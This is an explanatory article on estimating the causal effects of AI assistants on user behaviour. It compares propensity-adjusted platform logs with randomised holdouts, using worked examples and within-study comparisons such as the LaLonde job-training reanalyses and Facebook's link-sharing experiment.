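# Estimating how AI assistants change user behaviour: propensity-adjusted platform logs compared with randomised holdouts

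## What is being measured, and the two ways of measuring it

Companies that run AI assistants often want to know how the assistants change what people do, such as how many documents they finish, how long they spend on email, and how often they come back. A company can estimate this by withholding the assistant from a randomly chosen group and comparing that group with the people who have it. It can instead use the product's existing records to compare users with non-users, after adjusting for differences in their earlier behaviour. Using the records costs far less, so it matters how closely the resulting estimates match those from random withholding.

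Suppose a firm switches on an AI assistant in its word processor and email program. Six months later, staff who use the assistant each finish five documents a month, and staff who don't each finish three. The firm wants to know how much of that difference the assistant caused.

### The effect and the naive estimate

The effect of the assistant on a worker is the difference between what the worker did with it and what the same worker would have done over the same months without it. Statisticians write the outcome with the assistant as Y(1), the outcome without it as Y(0), and the causal effect as Y(1) − Y(0). *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) explains that individual effects can't be calculated directly because nobody observes both outcomes for the same person. A company can only hope to estimate an average. The average effect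 among people who actually use the assistant is called the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT).

The firm's gap of two documents is a naive estimate: the average for users minus the average for non-users, with no adjustment. It mixes two quantities:

naive estimate = ATT + selection bias

Selection bias is the part of the gap that would have existed without the assistant, because people who choose to use it differ from those who don't. If the firm's users would have finished four and a half documents without the assistant, it accounts for half a document of the gap and selection bias accounts for the other one and a half.

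Something like this probably happens with real office assistants. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams, with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Among workers who received Copilot, each extra weekly hour previously spent in Word was associated with a rise of about 1.6 percentage points in the share of weeks in which they used it, other past activity being equal. The randomised comparison, run on 2,525 regular Word users, detected no change in the number of documents they finished. The estimate was 0.03 extra documents a week on a base of 0.76, though a rise of up to about a tenth could not be ruled out. A firm that compared users with non-users could easily have credited Copilot with documents that keen Word users would have written anyway.

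The direction of the bias depends on the outcome being measured. Workers who read more email beforehand used Copilot slightly less, so a naive comparison of emails read could show a reduction even if Copilot had no effect.

### Withholding the assistant at random

A randomised holdout is a randomly chosen group of users from whom the company withholds the assistant. Because the choice is random, the group resembles the other users on average, even in traits that logs don't record, such as ambition and workload. Any later difference between the groups that is larger than chance would produce comes from the assistant.

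*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) describes a holdout that Facebook has run since 2013, in which 0.5% of users see no advertisements in their newsfeed. When someone joins Facebook, a hash function (a formula that turns the account's ID into an effectively random number) permanently assigns them to a group. Spotify's *What is a Holdback?* gives 1% to 5% of users as the common size. Companies tend to split people more evenly in trials before a full launch. In the Copilot trial, about half of the workers got the assistant.

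Random assignment controls only access, though, and people with access may not use the assistant. In the Copilot trial, about 10% of workers with a licence never used the tool, and the average licence holder used it in 41% of the weeks. The first estimate a holdout gives is therefore the intention-to-treat effect (ITT), the average effect of being offered access, whether or not the person uses it. The analyst computes it by comparing everyone who was offered access with everyone in the holdout. Dropping the people who ignored the offer would reintroduce selection bias, because the holdout still includes people who would have ignored it.

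To get from the effect of the offer to the effect of use, the analyst needs the take-up, the share of people offered the assistant who use it. If the offer does nothing for people who ignore it, the whole ITT comes from those who took the assistant up, thinned out by those who didn't. Dividing by take-up undoes the thinning:

ATT = ITT / take-up

If offering people an assistant saves them an average of one hour a week, and half of them use it, then it saves those users an average of two hours a week. This conversion goes back to *Accounting for No-Shows in Experimental Evaluation Designs* (Bloom, 1984), which dealt with people who sign up for a social programme and never attend. Peck, Litwok and Keele (2017) point out that the usual calculation ignores sampling error in the take-up rate, which matters more in a small trial than on a platform with millions of users.

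The division is valid under two conditions, which *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2022) sets out for experiments on Twitter. People in the holdout must have no access, and the offer must affect outcomes only through use, a condition economists call the exclusion restriction.

Some workers in the Copilot trial's control group obtained licences anyway. When this happens, the analyst divides the difference in outcomes between the groups by the difference in take-up, and the resulting estimate applies only to people whose use the offer changed. Control workers were also free to use ChatGPT, so the trial compared Copilot with whatever other tools they had available rather than with no AI.

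The exclusion restriction can also fail in ways that are harder to notice. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed three trials of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes computer code. At one of the companies, Accenture, developers offered Copilot also got a training session, and their managers encouraged them to adopt the tool. If the session helped a developer who then never opened the assistant, the division would include that gain in the assistant's estimated effect.

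A strict definition of "use" causes the same problem. Dillon and colleagues found that access to Microsoft 365 Copilot cut email time by 1.3 hours a week, and estimated a cut of 3.6 hours for workers who used it in at least half of the weeks. They attributed the entire saving to these regular users, so the larger figure is too high if occasional users also saved time.

### Adjusting the platform logs

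Platform logs, also called telemetry, are a product's records of what each user did and when. Microsoft's logs in the Copilot trial covered time spent reading email, meetings attended and the time from a document's first edit to its completion, but none of the content. Such records usually begin before the assistant was introduced, so an analyst can describe each person by past behaviour. A covariate is a recorded characteristic or past behaviour used to make people who use the assistant comparable with people who don't.

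With two or three covariates, an analyst could pair each user with a non-user who matches on all of them, but with hundreds, few users have an exact match. The analyst can instead use the propensity score, which is the probability that a person uses the assistant, given the covariates. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, proved that adjusting for this score is enough to remove the bias due to all the observed covariates. Two workers who each had a 60% chance of using the assistant may differ in many details, but across many such workers the recorded details balance out between those who used it and those who didn't. The analyst can match people on the score, reweight them by it, or sort them into bands and compare users with non-users within each band. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), for instance, uses 100 bands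 to compare people who had interacted with companion chatbots with people who had not.

The proof covers only observed covariates. For unobserved ones, the method needs an assumption called unconfoundedness, which means that among people with the same observed covariates, use is unrelated to what their outcomes would have been anyway. For example, one of two neighbours of the same age, weight and fitness might join a gym in January. Comparing their blood pressure in June is fair if that neighbour joined more or less on a whim, but not if they had just had a warning from the doctor and gave up salt the same week.

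The other assumption, overlap, is that every kind of person has some chance of using the assistant and some chance of not using it. If every night-shift nurse in a hospital drinks coffee, we cannot learn from the hospital's records how night-shift nurses sleep without it. The ATT requires only that every kind of person who uses the assistant also appears among the non-users. Kinds of people who never use it can be left out of the comparison.

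An analyst can check overlap by looking at the estimated scores, but no test can confirm unconfoundedness. In the Copilot trial, licence holders' earlier activity in Outlook, Teams and Word explained only 11.8% of the variation in how much they used the assistant. This suggests that frequent and infrequent users had similar earlier activity, which is promising for overlap. It doesn't establish whether unconfoundedness holds, because the unexplained 88% could come from chance, or from deadlines and enthusiastic managers, which also change a worker's output.

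The assumption can also hold for one outcome and fail for another in the same data. Young and Dillon studied an undisclosed Windows feature that Microsoft switched on at random for some devices in December 2022, while owners of similar devices could turn it on themselves. On a general measure of device performance, the adjusted logs recovered the experimental result. On the measure that the feature was meant to change, their best adjusted estimate was a fall of 54%, against a true fall of 43%. The covariates had explained almost none of the variation in that second measure. An analyst could have noticed this warning sign without an experiment, but could not have used it to work out the size of the error.

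### Why firms want the logs to work

A holdout loses the platform money and goodwill. Facebook withholds newsfeed advertisements from roughly 14.5 million people, according to Kellogg Insight's *Everyone Hates Ads on Social Media. Or Do They?* (2026), and gives up the revenue from showing them those ads. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) note in *Close Enough?* that advertisers may come under internal pressure to forgo a control group so that a campaign reaches more people. Spotify warns that when a feature is a clear improvement, the held-out users have a worse experience every day the holdout runs. A holdout also needs an owner, because without one it tends to run on for no purpose or end before anyone has read the result.

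People who like AI assistants may not want to give them up, which can bias a randomised trial. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, paid experienced developers $50 an hour to take part in a trial that randomly allowed or forbade AI for each programming task. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI, and an increasing number of developers declined to take part at all. METR therefore judged that its estimate of how much AI sped up the work was probably too low. A platform's holdout is less exposed to this bias, because users do not volunteer for it and cannot choose which tasks count. But they can still complain or switch to a rival's assistant, and if they switch, the holdout no longer measures what people do without an AI assistant.

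Holdouts can also end early. In the GitHub Copilot trials, the largest group of individually tracked developers with a long control period was at Microsoft, where the experiment began in September 2022. Only 8.5% of the developers with access signed up in the first two weeks, and reminders in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%. In April, earlier than planned, Microsoft opened the tool to the control group, whose members had heard about such assistants and were asking for access. The trial therefore ended soon after the two groups began to differ much in their use of the tool. Five of the 66 firms in the Microsoft 365 Copilot trial also left before the 24 weeks were up.

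A team also has to configure a holdout before the releases it is meant to measure, as the software company Datadog notes. A company that gave its assistant to everyone two years ago has no control group from that time, but it may well have the logs.

There is also an ethical argument for using logs. Critics have objected that platforms experiment on users with little consent. Milli and colleagues observe that when users choose a setting for themselves, the platform can make a comparison without manipulating anyone's experience.

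### Where the evidence comes from

Randomised trials have measured how access to particular AI assistants affected particular groups of workers. Other studies, such as *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, adjust for recorded behaviour but have no randomised holdout to check their estimates against. No published study appears to have compared estimates from adjusted logs with results from a holdout for the same assistant and users, so the size of the error for assistants has to be inferred.

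The inference rests on within-study comparisons from other products. These compare an observational estimate with the result of a randomised experiment on the same population, treatment and outcome. The largest concern links, advertisements and settings on Facebook and Twitter. Like an assistant's maker, those platforms had detailed logs on millions of people and treatments that did not reach users at random. The Twitter settings are most like an assistant in one respect, since users chose them, whereas Facebook's delivery system strongly influences who sees an advertisement. In the link-sharing study, *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, Eckles and Bakshy (2017) could adjust for past behaviours closely related to the one they were studying, an advantage that a study of a new assistant would lack. They caution against expecting the same success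 with rare or new behaviours.

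## How the adjusted estimate is computed and checked against a holdout

Netflix cannot make randomly chosen members play one of its games to find out whether playing keeps them subscribed. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou, Alexandre and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's analysts instead work out what the ideal experiment would be and then imitate it with the logs.

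The analyst picks a start date, as in an experiment, and takes covariates from before it and outcomes from after it. This order matters because, if an assistant leads people to open more documents, adjusting for the number of documents each person opened after getting it would subtract part of the assistant's effect.

The analyst also has to decide when to count someone as a user. Netflix records whether members try the new thing during a set window, and in one analysis it measured whether they were still subscribed two months after the window closed. If the analyst counted use and output over the same weeks, people with a lot to write would have more occasions to try the assistant, so their heavier workload would look like an effect of the assistant.

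### From covariates to an estimate

Suppose a company offers an assistant to 10,000 people, and its logs contain one useful covariate, whether each person was a heavy or light writer before the start date.

| | Users | Documents a week, users | Non-users | Documents a week, non-users | Propensity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy writers | 3,000 | 12 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.75 |
| Light writers | 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 4 | 0.17 |

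Users average 10.25 documents a week and non-users average 5, so the naive estimate is 5.25. Much of that gap exists because three-quarters of users are heavy writers, compared with one-sixth of non-users.

Here the propensity score is the share of each group that uses the assistant. With hundreds of covariates, the analyst estimates it with a statistical model, usually logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the covariates into a probability. Eckles and Bakshy, who had thousands of covariates, added a penalty that shrinks the weights so that the model doesn't fit noise. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, used a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can capture combinations of covariates that a simple regression misses.

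Once everyone has a score, the analyst can stratify, or sort people into bands by it. The estimate is the average of the gaps between users and non-users in each band, weighted by where the users are:

ATT = Σ (users in band ÷ all users) × (user average in band − non-user average in band)

The assistant appears to add two documents a week for heavy writers and one for light writers. Since 75% of users are heavy writers, the estimate is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.75 documents a week. Weighting the bands by everyone who was offered the assistant would give 1.4, which estimates the average effect if they all used it.

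Matching pairs each user with the non-user whose score is closest. There are three heavy-writing users for every heavy-writing non-user, so each of those non-users has to serve as a match three times. Weighting does the same thing without forming pairs. It leaves the users alone and counts each non-user e/(1 − e) times, where e is that person's propensity score:

ATT = user average − (Σ wY ÷ Σ w), with w = e/(1 − e) and both sums taken over non-users

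A heavy-writing non-user gets a weight of 0.75/0.25 = 3, and a light-writing one gets 0.2. The 1,000 heavy writers then count as 3,000 people and the 5,000 light writers as 1,000, the same mix as among the users. Their weighted average is 8.5 documents, so the difference is again 10.25 − 8.5 = 1.75.

Weights grow quickly as the score approaches 1. A non-user with a score of 0.99 counts 99 times, so a few unusual people can dominate the result. Milli and colleagues limited their influence by capping the weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles.

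### Checks that need no experiment

Before looking at any outcomes, the analyst checks balance, which is how closely the adjusted groups resemble each other on the recorded covariates. Netflix's rule is that the groups' averages on each covariate should differ by less than 0.2 standard deviations. If a covariate fails, the analyst changes the propensity model, perhaps by adding a squared term or a combination of two covariates, and checks balance again. Dehejia (2005), in *Practical propensity score matching*, argues that this search isn't data mining, because the analyst never sees how each change affects the estimated effect.

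Overlap needs a separate check, so Netflix's analysts look for propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9 and drop people outside that range if there are too many of them. This check mattered in their study of a new type of entertainment, which Chou and colleagues call Type X. Nearly all members had a tiny estimated chance of trying it, and those who did were probably unusual. When the researchers gave the analysis plan to a general-purpose AI model with no further tools, it ran an ordinary regression. Netflix's workflow, using the same model, dropped members with extreme scores and produced an estimate only a quarter as large. This smaller estimate applies only to members who could plausibly have either tried Type X or not, and without an experiment nobody can be sure that it is right even for them.

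A placebo test is a more direct check for confounding. The analyst estimates the assistant's "effect" on an outcome it cannot have changed, such as documents written in the month before launch, after removing that month's data from the covariates. If the estimate is far from zero, users and non-users already differed in ways that the remaining covariates do not capture.

Analysts can also calculate how strong an unrecorded influence would have to be to overturn a result. A high robustness score on this test is weak evidence that the adjusted estimate is correct. Young and Dillon obtained high scores for the outcome that the Windows feature was meant to change, but their adjusted estimates still did not match the experimental result.

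### Why better algorithms don't solve the problem

Stratifying, matching and weighting all rely on the propensity model being right. An analyst could instead fit a model to non-users, use it to predict what each user would have produced without the assistant, and subtract that prediction from what the user did produce, though this relies on the prediction being right.

Doubly robust estimation combines the two, and it works if either model is correct. Writing m for the predicted outcome without the assistant,

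ATT = average of (Y − m) over users − weighted average of (Y − m) over non-users

where the weights are again e/(1 − e). The non-users did not have the assistant, so any gap between their output and the prediction is the prediction's error, and the formula subtracts it. Suppose the outcome model is useless and predicts six documents for everybody. Users exceed the prediction by 4.25 and the weighted non-users exceed it by 2.5, which leaves 1.75. If the outcome model is right and the propensity model is wrong, the non-users' errors average zero within each group of writers, and the answer is 1.75 again.

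Double machine learning uses flexible algorithms for both models. The analyst fits them on one part of the data and applies them to another, because flexible models can overfit the data they were trained on. The formula also makes the estimate less sensitive to small errors in either model. Imbens and Xu say that methodologists now favour these combined methods.

Neither technique removes confounding by something the logs don't record. Suppose heavy writers with a deadline were more likely to try the assistant and would have written more anyway. The logs don't distinguish them from other heavy writers, so every method still compares 12 documents with 10. With a better algorithm, the analyst can compute 1.75 more reliably but still can't tell whether it is the effect of the assistant.

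### Scoring the estimate against the holdout

Suppose the company had also withheld the assistant from a random group, whose members average 6.7 documents a week. The 10,000 people who were offered it average 7.1, counting users and non-users together. The ITT is the difference, 0.4 documents a week. Dividing this by the 40% take-up gives an ATT of 1.0 documents a week.

The adjusted estimate of 1.75 documents a week is too high by 0.75, because the assistant's users would have written 9.25 documents a week without it, while the reweighted non-users wrote 8.5. This error occurred even though the two groups were perfectly balanced on the recorded covariate.

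The size of the remaining error depends on how it is measured. The naive estimate was off by 4.25 documents a week, and the adjustment removed 82% of that bias, but the adjusted estimate is still 75% too high. Researchers often report the share of bias removed, which can be large simply because the naive estimate was so inaccurate. Eckles and Bakshy add another measure, which divides the error by the largest possible overestimate. Here that is 9.25 documents, the error from crediting the assistant with everything its users wrote, so the remaining error is only 8% by this measure. The 75% matters most to a company deciding whether to pay for the assistant. If the assistant must add 1.5 documents a week to justify its price, the company would buy it based on the adjusted logs but not based on the holdout.

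The holdout's estimate has sampling error of its own, and this can hide the bias. Suppose the log-based estimate has a standard error of 0.05. Treating the errors in the two estimates as independent, the test statistic for the gap is

z = 0.75 ÷ √(0.05² + SE²)

where SE is the standard error of the holdout's ATT. If that is 0.25, z is about 2.9, and the company detects the bias. If it is 0.6, z is about 1.2, and the company would report that the two estimates are "statistically indistinguishable". The logs are equally wrong in both cases.

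The precision of the holdout estimate depends on the size of the holdout. If people's weekly output has a standard deviation of about four documents, the standard error is roughly 0.25 with a holdout of 2,000 people and roughly 0.6 with a holdout of 300. These figures include the effect of low take-up, since dividing the ITT by 0.4 also multiplies its standard error by 2.5. The smaller holdout's 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to 2.2, so it couldn't establish that the assistant has an effect.

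Steiner and Wong (2018), in *Assessing Correspondence Between Experimental and Nonexperimental Estimates in Within-Study Comparisons*, recommend combining the usual significance test with an equivalence test. The analyst decides in advance how large a difference would be tolerable, and concludes that the methods agree only if the data rule out a larger one. With a tolerance of half a document, the comparison with the holdout of 300 people would be inconclusive, because it would show neither a difference nor agreement. Checking whether both estimates are significant is a poor substitute, because two exact repeats of an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting an effect will agree on significance only 68% of the time.

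### Three ways to set up the comparison

The documents example compares users with non-users inside the offered group and uses the holdout only to supply the true answer. Milli and colleagues used this design on Twitter. It imitates what a company without a holdout would do, and everyone comes from the same population. The design requires the exclusion restriction to hold, which Milli and colleagues say might not be the case for friend suggestions. Someone who builds a network from the suggestions and then switches them off may go on using the platform more than someone who never had them. An assistant could have a similar effect on a person who learns a few techniques from it and then stops using it.

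Another design keeps the experiment's treated group and replaces its randomised control group with people from outside the experiment. Keller (2019), in *Preliminary Results from a Six-Arm within-Study Comparison*, notes that almost every within-study comparison before 2008 worked this way. The treated people are the same in both estimates, so any disagreement comes from the choice of control group. That disagreement is informative about selection only if the outside group is otherwise comparable. Eckles and Bakshy drew their outside group from the same Facebook population and measured everything the same way, and in that setting the estimate from adjusted logs nearly matched the experimental one.

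Researchers can also randomise people either to choose a treatment or to have one assigned. Shadish, Clark and Steiner (2008), in *Can Nonrandomized Experiments Yield Accurate Answers?*, did this with 445 psychology students and two 15-minute lessons, one in mathematics and one in vocabulary. They randomly selected 235 students and assigned each a lesson at random. The other 210 chose their own, and 62% chose vocabulary. Among students who were assigned a lesson, the mathematics lesson raised mathematics scores by 4.0 points. Among those who chose, the unadjusted difference between the two lesson groups was 5.0 points. Propensity scores built from 25 covariates, including test scores, mathematics anxiety and subject preferences, removed between 59% and 96% of the bias, depending on the method and the outcome.

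The choice of covariates mattered much more than the choice of method. When the researchers used only sex, age, marital status and ethnicity, stratification removed 17% of the bias for mathematics and 30% for vocabulary. Propensity scores based on these four variables still passed the balance checks on those variables. The imbalance was visible only in the remaining covariates, which a less thorough study would not have collected.

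Eckles and Bakshy raise a serious objection to this evidence. Each half had so few students that chance could explain the differences between the unadjusted and randomised estimates, so the experiment did not establish that there was a bias to remove. The gap for mathematics was only about one and a half standard errors. The students' choice was also unusually simple, because they all knew about both lessons and neither was more burdensome. People who could use an AI assistant may not know it exists or have time to learn it.

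Whichever design researchers use, the two estimates should differ only in how people came to be treated. Both should cover the same kinds of people, the same version of the product and the same dates, and measure the same outcome in the same way. Shadish and colleagues point out that in many earlier comparisons the outside control group lived elsewhere or answered a different version of the questionnaire, and either difference could have caused the estimates to disagree.

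Both estimates must also describe the same effect. An intention-to-treat (ITT) estimate from the holdout measures the effect of being offered the assistant, so it is not comparable with an average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) from the logs, which measures the effect on people who used it. If some people in the holdout get the assistant anyway, the experiment measures the effect only on people who used the assistant because it was offered, while the logs include everyone who used it, as *Replicating Experimental Impact Estimates With Nonexperimental Methods* explains. Dropping people with extreme propensity scores from the logs also makes the two estimates cover different people, unless the analyst drops the same kinds of people from the experiment.

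### The job-training dispute

Within-study comparisons go back to a 1986 paper by the economist Robert LaLonde. He used the National Supported Work demonstration, an American programme that offered up to a year of supervised training to people with very poor job prospects, including former drug addicts, former offenders and women on welfare. The programme assigned places at random, and the randomised comparison showed that training raised annual earnings by $886 for men and $851 for women.

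LaLonde then replaced the randomised controls with people from two national surveys, the Current Population Survey (CPS) and the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID), and applied the adjustments economists commonly used at the time. With the full CPS group, the regression estimates for men ranged from a loss of $8,870 to a gain of $1,714, and tests of how well each model fitted the data were little help in choosing between the models.

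The survey groups were a poor match from the start. Men in the experiment had earned about $3,000 in 1975, compared with $14,000 in the CPS group and $19,000 in the PSID group. *Fragility in Average Treatment Effect on the Treated under Limited Covariate Support* (2025) attributes the failure to this lack of overlap and argues that it doesn't discredit observational methods in general.

Dehejia and Wahba (1998), in *Causal Effects in Non-Experimental Studies*, reanalysed the same data using propensity scores and reported accurate estimates. They kept only men whose 1974 earnings were also known, to adjust for two years of earnings before training. This left 185 of the 297 trainees, and in this smaller group the experimental effect was $1,794.

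Smith and Todd (2003) replied in *Does Matching Overcome Lalonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?* that the success was fragile, because the estimates changed greatly with the covariates in the score and the sample of men. Matching worked best when they compared changes in earnings rather than levels, which removes fixed differences such as where people lived and how each survey measured pay.

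In his 2005 response, Dehejia objected that Smith and Todd had taken propensity models built for one sample and applied them to others, where they left covariates unbalanced. He chose a new model for each sample and got close to the experimental result every time. He then swapped the models between samples to see how much the answers moved. With the CPS controls, the results were:

| Sample of trainees | Experiment | Matching, model chosen for this sample | Matching, models chosen for the other samples |
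|---|---|---|---|
| LaLonde | $886 | $880 | −$1,419 and −$473 |
| Dehejia and Wahba | $1,794 | $1,589 | $1,867 and $1,283 |
| Smith and Todd | $2,717 | $2,705 | −$77 and $184 |

Dehejia concluded that a careful researcher would have trusted the method for his and Wahba's sample but rejected it for the other two because its estimates were so unstable. On this view, the instability was a sign that the method wasn't working.

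That is a reasonable defence of the checks, but it also weakens the evidence from the near-perfect matches. The $880 estimate had a standard error of $817, so its closeness to the experimental estimate of $886 was mostly luck. Swapped models may also fail just because they leave covariates unbalanced, so Dehejia tried a range of models that balanced them. For LaLonde's sample, the ten best-fitting of these gave estimates that were neither close to $886 nor centred on it.

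### What four decades of reanalysis have settled

Imbens and Xu applied nine adjustment methods, from ordinary regression to double machine learning, to Dehejia and Wahba's sample. With the CPS controls, the unadjusted gap was a loss of $8,497, but all nine adjusted estimates were positive and several were close to the experimental figure of $1,794. After the researchers dropped people without good counterparts, the estimates clustered around the new experimental figure of $1,911. With the PSID controls, every method gave a negative estimate after the same procedure, against an experimental figure of $306, although the samples were so small that chance could explain the difference. They conclude that the choice of method matters little once overlap is good, because the methods all estimate the same adjusted difference. That difference may not be the causal effect.

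Imbens and Xu's placebo test suggests that adjustment had not made the trainees and controls comparable. They estimated the effect of training on earnings in 1975, before the training began. The randomised comparison correctly gave a result near zero, but every adjusted estimate showed a large loss, even with the CPS controls that had performed so well for earnings after training. Imbens and Xu suspect that the famous CPS result gave researchers false confidence, and they describe that combination of trainees and controls as an outlier.

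Effects on particular kinds of people were even harder to recover. In the full CPS comparison, one method matched the average effect closely, but its estimates for individual trainees' profiles ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, compared with −$236 to $3,817 in the experiment. A company that trusts its logs to estimate an assistant's average effect should therefore be more cautious about using them to identify which users benefit.

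Researchers still test new methods on these data. *Looking Forward to Constructing Better Causal Comparisons* (2026) tests choosing controls by their predicted earnings without training. Chou and colleagues ran Netflix's workflow on 20 resampled copies of the data and got a median error of 19% with the CPS controls and 52% with the PSID controls. The software's automated reviewer did not certify the PSID estimate in 19 of the 20 runs because the overlap was so poor.

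Imbens and Xu contrast the training data with a survey of lottery players in Massachusetts, which researchers had used to study how winnings affect work. The lottery data passed the placebo tests. The prizes depended largely on luck, but the researchers also had six years of earlier earnings for each player, while LaLonde had one. Many platforms have a similarly long record of what each user did before an assistant became available. This record can capture steady habits well, but it won't show a new deadline or a change of job that led someone to try the assistant that week.

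## Facebook link sharing, where past-behaviour logs nearly matched the experiment

A study of how links spread on Facebook produced one of the closest matches between adjusted logs and a large platform experiment. When someone posts a news story, some friends post it too because they saw it in their news feed, while others would have posted it anyway because friends tend to read the same websites. Eckles and Bakshy used Facebook's records of past behaviour to separate influence from shared interests, and checked their estimate against a randomised experiment.

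### Hiding links at random

Bakshy, Marlow and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of Social Networks in Information Diffusion*, describe the experiment, which ran for seven weeks between August and October 2010. They randomised pairs of one user and one link, so the same person could see one link and miss another. When a sampled pair's link was about to appear in the user's feed, Facebook's software either showed it or hid it. Once hidden, a link stayed out of that user's feed, however many other friends posted it. The experiment covered 253 million users, 76 million links and 1.2 billion pairs.

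Few holdouts disrupt a platform as little as this one, which hid such a small fraction of pairs that a link still reached, on average, more than 99% of its potential audience. Everyone in both groups was about to see the link, so the difference between the groups is the ATT and doesn't need to be divided by a take-up rate.

The block covered only the feed. Friends could still send the link in a private message, post it on the user's wall or email it. The researchers dropped a pair if the user clicked the link elsewhere on Facebook, but they could not observe activity off the site. The experiment therefore measures the effect of seeing a link in the feed beyond that of other ways of coming across it.

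An analyst could also easily mistake shared interests for influence. In the hidden pairs, some users posted a link soon after a friend did, even though Facebook had kept the friend's story out of their feed. Their median delay was 20 hours, against 6 hours for users whose feeds could include the story. In ordinary logs, both cases would look like one friend copying another.

### Replacing the control group

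To imitate a company with no experiment, Eckles and Bakshy replaced the hidden pairs with a sample of ordinary pairs in which the user had not seen the link in the feed. Eckles (2015), in *Statistical and causal inference in social networks*, explains that they had to take a sample because every combination of a user and a link is a possible pair. They also kept only the cases in which a user had seen the link from a single friend.

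In the 2021 journal version, Eckles and Bakshy report 215 million observations from the experiment, 660 million in the substitute control group, and a naive estimate that was over 300% too high. Their earlier manuscript gives these figures as 220 million, 677 million and 320%. The individual relative risks and the breakdown by popularity come from the manuscript.

Both estimates use the same exposed pairs, in which users went on to post 0.130% of the links they saw in the feed. The estimates can differ only in their figure for how often those users would have posted the same links without seeing them there.

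Eckles and Bakshy estimated this from the logs using propensity scores, here the probability that a given user would see a given link. They fitted a separate model for each of about 3,700 web domains (the sites that links lead to, such as nytimes.com), because people may see and share a newspaper story for very different reasons than a music video. Within each domain they stratified the pairs by score, as in the documents example, and then combined the domains. For nytimes.com, the weighting mattered because the users most likely to see a link were also the most likely to post it, whether or not they had seen it.

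### Which records removed the bias

In the experiment, users posted 0.019% of the links that Facebook hid from them, so seeing a link made them 6.8 times as likely to post it. This ratio is called the relative risk. Bakshy and colleagues, who also counted links that several friends had posted, had reported a relative risk of 7.37. The naive comparison gave 28.5.

The table shows how the estimate changed with the covariates in the propensity model. The last two columns give the percentage by which each estimate exceeds the experimental one, first for relative risk and then for risk difference (the chance of posting with exposure minus the chance without it).

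| Covariates | Relative risk | Excess, relative risk | Excess, risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (naive) | 28.5 | 320% | 13% |
| Age and gender | 22.4 | 231% | 12% |
| Basic individual covariates | 20.0 | 195% | 11% |
| Basic, plus sharing from 3,703 other domains | 11.6 | 71% | 7% |
| Basic, plus sharing from the same domain | 8.8 | 29% | 4% |
| All 3,719 covariates | 7.4 | 10% | 2% |
| Experiment | 6.8 | – | – |

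Adjusting for age and gender, which many outside researchers would have, removed little of the bias. The basic covariates added each person's number of friends, days active, counts of posts, comments and likes, and number of links shared in a month, but the estimate was still almost three times the true figure. General activity did not predict well whether someone would have posted a particular story anyway.

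Adding one closely related behaviour, the number of links from the same domain that the user had posted in the six months before the experiment, brought the relative risk down to 8.8. Someone who often posts stories from a newspaper probably reads it, and probably has friends who read it too, so the count captures much of what makes friends post the same story independently. Eckles and Bakshy had chosen this variable beforehand because they expected it to matter. Adjusting for only this count, age and gender gave a relative risk of 8.9.

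Records of sharing from thousands of other domains could partly substitute for the same-domain count. A person who posts from two national newspapers is more likely to read a third, and the model can pick up such patterns much as a recommendation system does. Without the same-domain count, these records and the basic covariates still left the estimate 71% too high. The records were most useful when added to the same-domain count, where they cut the excess from 29% to 10%. Eckles (2012) first reported the result in the thesis *Identifying peer effects in online communication*, and noted there that the method works at least when good measures of closely related past behaviour are available.

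The final estimate of 7.4 is statistically indistinguishable from the experiment's 6.8, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 6.7 to 8.2, so an overstatement of about a fifth remains possible. The fully adjusted relative risk also changed as the researchers revised the analysis, having been 8.7 in Eckles's 2015 slides. A company without an experiment would have seen its estimate fall from 28.5 to 20, then to 8.8 and 7.4, as it added more records, without knowing how much further it should fall.

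### Why the scale matters

Measured as a risk difference, even the naive estimate looks close to the experimental one. Seeing a link raised the chance of posting it by 0.111 percentage points in the experiment and by 0.126 points in the naive comparison, which is only 13% higher.

The 320% error in the relative risk and the 13% error in the risk difference come from the same mistake. The naive comparison put the chance of posting without exposure at 0.0046%, about a quarter of the true 0.019%. The relative risk divides by this chance, so the ratio comes out about four times too large. The risk difference subtracts it from 0.130%, and changes much less because both 0.0046% and 0.019% are small compared with 0.130%.

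The risk difference could hardly have been overstated by much, because people seldom posted a link that they hadn't seen in the feed. An analyst who credited the feed with every post by an exposed user would have overstated the effect by only 17%. The naive estimate overstated it by 13%, which Eckles and Bakshy calculate is 76% of the largest possible error. They conclude that the naive estimate barely improved on attributing all sharing to influence from friends.

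The share of bias that adjustment removes also depends on whether the effect is expressed as a ratio or a difference. Adjusting for the full set of covariates removed 97% of the bias in the relative risk but 88% of the bias in the risk difference. Adjusting for the basic covariates plus same-domain sharing removed 91% and 71%, respectively. The choice of scale can even reverse a comparison between groups. Bakshy and colleagues found that as more friends posted a link, the effect of seeing it grew in percentage points but shrank as a ratio, because users with many such friends were more likely to post the link even without seeing it in the feed.

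With an office assistant, the error in an adjusted estimate is likely to look smaller as a ratio than as a difference, because people would have done most of the work anyway. In the earlier example of the 10,000 staff, the adjusted estimate was 75% too high as a difference. As a ratio of users' output with the assistant to their output without it, the same estimate is 1.21 against a true 1.11, only 9% too high. A claim that adjusted logs came "within 10%" of an experiment therefore means little unless readers also know the scale and how common the outcome would have been without the treatment.

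### Domains that few people had shared before

The overall result depends heavily on popular websites, because the average weights each domain by its exposures and more than 58% of exposures came from the most popular tenth of domains. Eckles and Bakshy therefore divided the domains into fifths by how many people had shared links from them in the six months before the experiment.

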